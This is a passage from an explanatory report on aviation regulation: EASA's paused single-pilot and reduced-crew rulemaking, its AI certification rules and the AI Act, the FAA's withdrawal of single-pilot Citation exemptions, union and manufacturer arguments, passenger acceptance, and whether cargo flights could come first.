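In January 2025, before the research was finished, EASA postponed its planned decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

In June 2025 EASA paused work on new crew rules because its research project had found no way to demonstrate equivalent safety with current cockpits. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA wants cockpits to have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic safety backups before it reconsiders eMCO.

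EASA calls such a cockpit a "smart cockpit". Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the agency wants manufacturers to prove the safety benefit with data and experience from "normal two-pilot operations". Starting with two pilots is sensible because they can catch the new system's mistakes while engineers learn how often it makes them. Airlines could record every false alarm and every error the system noticed before either pilot did.

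Two-pilot flights can't supply all the evidence for the safety case. They don't show how a pilot behaves after five hours alone, or whether that pilot would notice the system's mistakes without a colleague. Someone would still have to run long trials with one pilot, first in simulators and later perhaps in flight with a safety pilot aboard.

The condition also affects the business case. A manufacturer has to develop the smart cockpit, the expensive part, first and sell it as a safety improvement to airlines that will still pay for two pilots. This may be a useful requirement, since a system that doesn't help two pilots is unlikely to replace one of them, but it makes the investment riskier. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expected projects such as Airbus's DragonFly to remain at the research stage for some years because they lacked regulatory support.

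EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists RMT.0739 as "on hold" and gives no date for resuming it. The task's new title refers to the safe deployment of "advanced flight deck technologies (smart cockpits)" and does not mention crew size. The plan marks the research on eMCO and SiPO as completed. The 2030 date is therefore no longer reliable, although EASA has not ruled out eMCO.

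### Separate rules for AI

EASA is writing its AI rules under another task, RMT.0742, which covers all of aviation, including air traffic control, drones and maintenance. It published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for comment on 10 November 2025.

The proposal contains general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's scale, from assistance to supervised teamwork. The assurance requirements draw on the learning assurance methods in EASA's *Concept Paper*.

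The proposal also responds to the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including good data, technical records, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which changes the EU's main aviation law so that the Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules. This lets EASA fit the requirements into the certification system that manufacturers already use.

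The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, which is difficult to apply to single-pilot flying. If the only pilot collapses and the ground link fails, only an automatic monitor, such as the one in EASA's Proposed Issue 3, could oversee the system. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such a monitor respects the purpose of a rule that calls for human oversight.

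The plan divides RMT.0742 into four parts:

1. A general specification for trustworthy AI in aviation, with a final decision due in 2027.
2. Guidance on how companies can comply with it, also due in 2027.
3. Changes to the rules for the areas of aviation named in Article 108, with consultation planned for early 2026 and adoption in 2027.
4. Changes for other areas, such as airports, due in 2028.

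EASA needs a second proposal to turn the general requirements in NPA 2025-07 into rules for particular areas of aviation. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date. Ryan reported in September 2026 that the second proposal had not yet been published. Comments on the first had closed in March, but EASA had not published its responses. The consultation planned for early 2026 was therefore late, and the 2027 target for the final rules looks hard to meet.

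### Why neither set of rules is enough

Regulators would use the AI rules to decide whether a machine-learned function does its job reliably enough, and the crew rules to decide whether one pilot with that function is as safe as two pilots. A speech recogniser could meet every AI requirement and still not replace a second pilot who would notice that the captain is confused.

| What regulators change | What an airline could then do |
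|---|---|
| Only the AI rules | Give two pilots a machine-learned assistant |
| Only the crew rule, for eMCO | Let one of two pilots rest, with conventional automation or AI that the regulator approves case by case |
| Both, as EASA first planned them | Let one of two pilots rest, with a Level 1 or Level 2 assistant |
| The crew rule for SiPO, and AI rules that include Level 3 | Fly with one pilot and a virtual copilot that can take over, if the safety case succeeds |

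Even if EASA completed both tasks as it first planned them, a single-pilot airliner with a virtual copilot would still be illegal. RMT.0739 dealt with extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), and NPA 2025-07 covers AI only up to Level 2. A virtual copilot would need Level 3 authority if the only pilot collapsed.

A manufacturer could avoid part of the problem of certifying AI by using conventional software for the emergency functions and machine learning only for advice. It would still need a change to the crew rule, which requires a second pilot even if the AI is certified.

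### The American evidence: one pilot in older Citations

The FAA has no European-style programme for eMCO, but for more than 40 years it granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain jets certified for two. In September 2026 it decided to end the exemptions for older Cessna Citations, which affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

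When the FAA granted the first exemption in 1984, it expected the flights to provide data that might support a more general rule. Later it gave exemptions to training companies, which trained and checked pilots and then signed their logbooks to let them fly alone. In 2024 the FAA discovered that some companies were offering this training under another company's exemption, and it began a detailed review.

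The review found incomplete records, flight training in a type of simulator that the exemption did not allow, and improper checks by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. Of the 14 exemption holders in one category of flight school, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended. The arrangement was also weak because a training company had no further contact with its pilots after signing them off, so a pilot might not know that the exemption had ended.

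Two accidents added to the concern. In May 2025 a Citation with one pilot crashed, killing all six people aboard and injuring eight on the ground. An examiner had given the pilot an improper check six months earlier. In December 2025 another Citation that required two pilots crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, without a qualified second pilot aboard. Investigators had not determined the cause of either accident when the FAA published its decision.

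The FAA also compared 18 years of accidents and found that Citations certified for two pilots but flown by one had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified for one pilot. Both groups were flown by one pilot, so the difference suggests that certification, equipment or training matters when a pilot flies alone. The comparison doesn't measure how much safer the same aircraft would have been with two pilots.

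The rate is also per aircraft, not per flight hour. The older jets' accident rate per hour would be the same as the others' if each flew twice as many hours, and four times as high if each flew half as many. The FAA said it had made conservative assumptions about how many pilots were aboard, but the missing flight hours are a serious gap after four decades of exemptions that were meant to produce data.

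Industry groups challenged the figures. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) and the Citation Jet Pilots association asked for a 90-day pause and a joint working group (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*). In October the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, agreed to keep talking. He accepted that the decision had appeared abrupt but said it rested on years of data (AIN, 2026, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*).

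One possible route is a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft. An owner might install the equipment that lets one pilot fly the similar CE-501, complete extra training, and then apply for single-pilot approval. Bedford thought the idea was worth examining further. Ryan quotes Bedford's test for any exemption: "Can we find an alternative that will give us an equivalent level of safety?" The FAA has not announced a policy change or a timetable.

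In 1984 the FAA allowed one pilot partly because no data specifically showed a loss of safety. Both EASA and the FAA now expect the applicant to show that safety would not fall. Unlike the Citation training companies, an airline employs its pilots and supervises them continuously, which makes fraud and forgotten renewals less likely. But it would still have to prove that its lone pilots were as safe as its crews.

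#### American rules for AI

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles for approving AI but not detailed certification requirements. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in service, and favours starting with uses where an error would do little harm. EASA's approach is similar on both points.

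The FAA can write special conditions for a new design feature that its existing rules don't cover. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval for one machine-learned function without waiting for a complete set of AI rules. As in Europe, that approval would not change the two-pilot rule for airlines.

### What manufacturers and unions want

Airbus argues that eMCO would organise rest better by letting pilots arrange their time in the cockpit more flexibly during the cruise. The argument has some merit, because a tired pilot who sleeps for two hours may be more alert for the landing. But DLR's small trial suggested that some of the fatigue may move to the pilot who stays awake. Airbus also has a commercial interest in selling airliners that need fewer pilots on long flights.

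The unions say cost is the real motive. In August 2025, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), the transport workers' federation ITF and the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA put their case to ICAO in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, which argues that eMCO "is not solving an existing or potential safety problem". The 44 European countries had also named lower operating costs as one of industry's motives. A commercial motive does not make a design unsafe, though, and many aviation improvements have saved both lives and money.

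The three federations have strong evidence on some points. They say that no good data exist on the effects of long periods alone in an airliner cockpit, and that researchers lack risk models for one pilot at the controls. The European countries had asked ICAO for better risk-assessment methods three years earlier, so both sides agreed that better ways to assess the risk were needed. The federations also point out that in-flight sleep is often poor and that experienced pilots pass on their skills by flying with newer ones.

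Some of the federations' other claims go further than the evidence. They say automation "cannot compensate" for a missing pilot without compromising safety, but EASA's research reached a narrower conclusion, about current cockpits. They also called AI's prospects in aviation uncertain for "even the most elementary of applications". Since then, assistants have flown in European trials, and language models have completed most of the tasks in a simulated emergency benchmark. None of these systems has shown the reliability an airliner needs, but there is now little doubt about their basic ability.

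EASA and the federations also disagree about the safety standard. EASA requires at least an equivalent level of safety overall, while the federations want any change to improve safety and not reduce it "in any area". A virtual copilot that prevented 20 accidents caused by wrong altitudes but allowed five caused by bad decisions would meet EASA's standard but not the federations'. The total number of accidents matters most to passengers, but estimates of that total are uncertain, and a regulator has good reason to worry about relying on large, unproven gains in one area to make up for known losses in another.

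In *RCO update the fight to keep two pilots on the flight deck* (2025), ALPA accuses EASA of supporting the advocates of eMCO and warns that pressure for eMCO continues despite the pause, under the name of smart cockpits. The accusation is hard to reconcile with EASA publishing unfavourable research and pausing its own rulemaking. ALPA's fear of a gradual path to one pilot is better founded, since the European countries described that path themselves in 2022.

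The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, considers "black box" AI systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track how they reach their decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, including one that recognises runways and has its answers checked by conventional software. The ECA's demand is more reasonable for a system that chooses an airport or diagnoses a failure, because a pilot needs to know why it gave that advice and investigators would need a record of its reasoning after an accident.

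ALPA and IFALPA lead "Safety Starts with 2", a campaign for at least two pilots on the flight deck of every passenger aircraft. ITF joined it under a resolution from its 2024 congress, where unions represented nearly 16.5 million transport workers. The resolution commits ITF to oppose eMCO and any future cut in crew requirements. ITF says it supports AI and automation that help a crew of two.

The unions' commitment to oppose every future cut in crew size leaves little room for new evidence. They are protecting their members' jobs as well as passengers, and they would still have jobs to protect after a successful safety case. Manufacturers want people to trust their systems but have made that harder by withholding details. In 2022 the European Union recommended openly recording concerns about jobs and pay, and explaining why they fall outside a safety assessment. That would at least make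 it easier to judge the safety arguments separately.

### Would passengers accept one pilot?

Most changes to aviation safety standards attract little public attention, because people trust the system and the details are technical. The European countries warned ICAO that single-pilot flying would attract more, since anyone can understand what it means to remove a pilot. They wanted regulators to make the decision openly and explain the safety case to the public.

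ALPA's president says passengers "won't accept" single-pilot operations. Existing surveys give some support for this, but many cover a more extreme change. In 2017 the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people on flying without any pilot, and 54% said they were unlikely to take such a flight, while 17% said they were likely to. People might be more willing to fly with one pilot and an automatic backup, so these figures are of little use for estimating how many would refuse.

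People may also choose differently when buying a ticket than they say they would in a survey. Few passengers check the aircraft type before booking, and fewer know how many pilots a long flight carries. A cheaper fare might persuade some of them to fly with a single pilot. But one fatal accident involving a lone pilot could draw wide news coverage of crew size and drive passengers away from those flights, whatever the overall accident rate.

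A useful survey would describe a specific flight, explain what happens if the pilot collapses, and ask people to choose between real fares. It should also test several descriptions of the crew arrangement, because "one pilot" and "one pilot with a certified automatic landing system" will probably get different answers. Public acceptance could decide whether politicians are willing to change the crew rule, although certifying an aircraft doesn't require it.

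### Could cargo flights come first?

Cargo airlines don't have to persuade passengers to accept a single pilot, and a crash would kill far fewer people aboard. In 2018 a bill in the US House of Representatives included a research programme on single-pilot cargo aircraft, but Congress dropped the programme after ALPA campaigned against it. The 2026 edition of EASA's safety plan mentions fully autonomous cargo aircraft among the developments that regulators must prepare for.

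The law gives freight little advantage over passenger flights. A cargo jet has to meet the same certification standards as the passenger version, and the two-pilot rules for jets cover both. Europe's operating rule may exempt turboprop freighters. As EASA summarises it, the rule requires two pilots on a turboprop with more than nine passenger seats, and a freighter may have none. But large turboprops have type certificates that require two pilots, so the manufacturer would still need a new approval for the aircraft.

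Freight also has safety problems. Many cargo flights operate at night, when a lone pilot would find it hardest to stay awake. Most freighters have no cabin crew to check on the pilot. People under the flight path face much the same danger from a freighter as from a passenger jet of the same size.

Flying cargo first would produce useful evidence on workload, fatigue and the mistakes that a virtual copilot catches, because these arise on ordinary flights. It would provide much less evidence on pilot incapacitation. If 500 single-pilot freighters each flew 3,000 hours a year, and pilots collapsed once per million hours, the fleet would have one or two collapses a year. It would need about 2,000 years to accumulate the 3,000 successful recoveries that would demonstrate a failure rate below one in 1,000. Safe cargo flights could therefore support other parts of a passenger airliner's safety case,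 but the manufacturer would still have to prove the recovery system mainly through tests.
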